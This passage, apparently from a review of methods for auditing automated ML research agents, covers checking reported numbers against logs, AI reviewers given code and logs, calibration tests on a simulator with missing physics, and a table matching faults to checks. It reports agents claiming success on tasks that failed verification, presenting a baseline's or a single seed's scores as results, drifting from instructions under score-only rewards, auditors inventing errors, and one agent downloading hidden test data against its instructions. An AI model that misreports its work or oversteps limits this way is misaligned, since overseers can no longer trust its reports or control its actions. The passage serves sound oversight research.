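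A paper that presented Run 2's result as a tuning rule for peLASSO would therefore be misleading, even if the score were accurate. A program can stop an agent from editing the evaluator, but it can't easily enforce an instruction such as "do not combine methods". The loop also rewards only the score. The log lets a reader see when the drift began, but it doesn't prevent it.

### Matching numbers to logs

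Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that checks every number in a report against the log. An agent has to mark each number with the file and line it came from, and the program checks that the number matches that line. Dong planted errors in short reports on scientific calculations. The program found all 49 cases in which the report, results file and log disagreed, and it flagged no correct report. But it found none of the 25 cases in which all three contained the same wrong value. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the answer from the code. Two of its flags rested on wrong calculations.

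The AI auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 correct reports, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. Eight of these flags identified real mistakes that Dong, the evaluator, had made in preparing the material, so the actual false-alarm rate was lower.

Checking numbers is much harder without source marks. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked numbers by hand in 18 papers written by agents. Of 53 unsupported results, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper reported the baseline's score as the new method's, and others reported the score from a single seed as an average. Searching for the number anywhere in the files accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers. This error is especially likely in sweeps, because their logs contain hundreds of similar scores.

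Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches the files for a number and also compares the words around the number with the names attached to it in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all ten. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 were right. But it certified only about a third of the correct numbers in papers that weren't used to develop it, so a missing certificate is no evidence of an error. A language model accepted 95% of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

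For a sweep, it is safer to have a script fill in the report's tables directly from the log, using each run's identifier, than to rely on the agent's own account. The survey of research agents cites a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, although none passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system required verification.

### AI reviewers with code and logs

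An AI reviewer can look for faults that no fixed rule describes, but it needs more than the report. Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, 200 projects for each of four faults. Half of the projects contained the fault. The table gives the share of faulty projects that the model found and, in brackets, the share of sound projects that it wrongly flagged:

| | Report only | Report, logs and code |
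|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% (52%) | 87% (42%) |
| Leaked data | 47% (56%) | 83% (22%) |
| Misused metric | 42% (44%) | 76% (29%) |
| Result selected by its test score | 32% (25%) | 67% (27%) |

Given only the report, the model had an overall accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised it to 74%. Even at that accuracy, if one run in ten had a fault in practice, more than three quarters of the model's flags would be false alarms.

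Newer models do much better at finding claims that contradict the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of its work. The test used 50 claims from one of the system's projects, 25 of them altered to make the results look better. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, well below the 0.667 it would have got by flagging every claim. The test covers only misreporting, so an accurate report of an unfair comparison would pass.

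How the record is organised also matters. The same model did worse with the files of two other systems. In one case, only three of six audits detected an inflated figure, because the summary pointed to another file that contained the true value.

Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The audit agent also exposed a real problem with the research agent, which had downloaded hidden test data against its instructions. The team restored an earlier saved state and reran the later rounds.

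AI reviewers are weakest at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had created all seven of the errors they missed by removing information from the papers. An untuned baseline or a missing ablation is a similar omission, so the reviewer should have a list of experiments to look for.

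The choice of model also matters. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection rates for three frontier models with the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. The amount of material reviewed at once matters even more. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 50–60% of the errors planted in papers when it reviewed them singly or in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also invented errors. An agent should therefore review the runs of a sweep a few at a time and use a program to confirm that every quoted line exists.

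Ordinary programs are still better at checks that compare many rows. Dong's AI auditor missed all 20 data tables with a shuffled target column and all 20 with duplicated rows. Of all 140 faulty tables, a program written from the data's documentation flagged 92 and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so it makes sense to use both.

### A simulator with missing physics

A result can pass all these checks and still be wrong because the analysis relies on a model that doesn't fit. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests whether agents notice this. The agent must measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent gets a simulator and the data from one heating experiment, and can design four more. For each property, it reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the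 true value.

The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. In some tasks, the agent's simulator lacks part of the physics. For example, it may assume that conductivity is constant when it actually rises with temperature, or leave out a glued joint. On these tasks, the ranges of a well-calibrated agent should still contain the truth about 95% of the time. The table gives the actual share and the cost per task, at the default setting and with more reasoning:

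| | Default | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% ($1.56) | 98% ($5.55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% ($1.04) | 100% ($3.10) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% ($0.14) | 97% ($1.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% ($0.07) | 89% ($1.61) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% ($0.01) | 90% ($0.09) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% ($0.32) | 45% ($0.39) |

Three open-weight models scored between 20% and 38%. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 38% despite writing about as much as Opus at its highest setting, so more reasoning alone is not enough for a high score.

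Fable and Astra succeeded by designing experiments in which the simulator's assumptions held. In one practice task, the plate's true conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as the plate got hotter. Opus heated the plate strongly each time and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with a range from 0.68 to 0.72. Astra's ranges usually contained the true value even when it did not name the missing physics.

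Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges had no effect. Telling them Astra's strategy brought their estimates closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, so the share of ranges that contained the truth rose by at most seven percentage points.

Astra and the current Claude models predicted a further, hidden measurement within their stated range every time, even when the properties they reported were wrong, so a test of predictions would have missed the errors. Weston and colleagues studied only heat conduction, but a sweep used to predict a large training run from small ones also relies on a fitted curve. A close fit to the small runs doesn't prove that the curve holds for larger ones. An agent can test this by leaving the largest run its compute budget allows out of the fit and predicting that run's score first.

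### Which check for which fault

The costs below are for a script like Karpathy's, with five-minute trials. Most of them are rough estimates.

| Fault | Check | Evidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored setting | Change it, keep the seed and compare the parameters | Reasoning; fits two of Li's bugs | Two or three very short runs |
| Leaked data | Compare the splits; shuffle the labels before splitting | Reasoning for both; an AI reviewer with logs and code found 83% of leaks, with 22% false alarms | Seconds to minutes for the comparison, one trial for the shuffle |
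| Evaluation mismatch | Score cases with known answers; vary the batch size | Known answers and related tests found 54 of 57 planted defects; reasoning for batch size | A few evaluations, no training |
| Frozen layer | Run torchtest2 on one batch, or TrainCheck during training | 78% of planted bugs of all kinds; 18 of 20 real errors | About a second; usually under 2% of training time |
| Undertuned baseline | Reproduce the published score, then tune with an equal budget | Reasoning, plus the AdamW comparison, where claimed speedups of 2 shrank to 1.4 or less | About eight hours if the new method had 100 trials |
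| Lucky seed | Run the baseline against itself; retrain the winner on new seeds and score it once on untouched data | Statistical reasoning; one of Shin's three winners failed on the holdout | 32 runs, under three hours, to detect a difference as large as the seed noise |
| Misreported number | Mark each number's source and compare it with the log | 49 of 49 contradictions, but 0 of 25 errors repeated in every file | Seconds |
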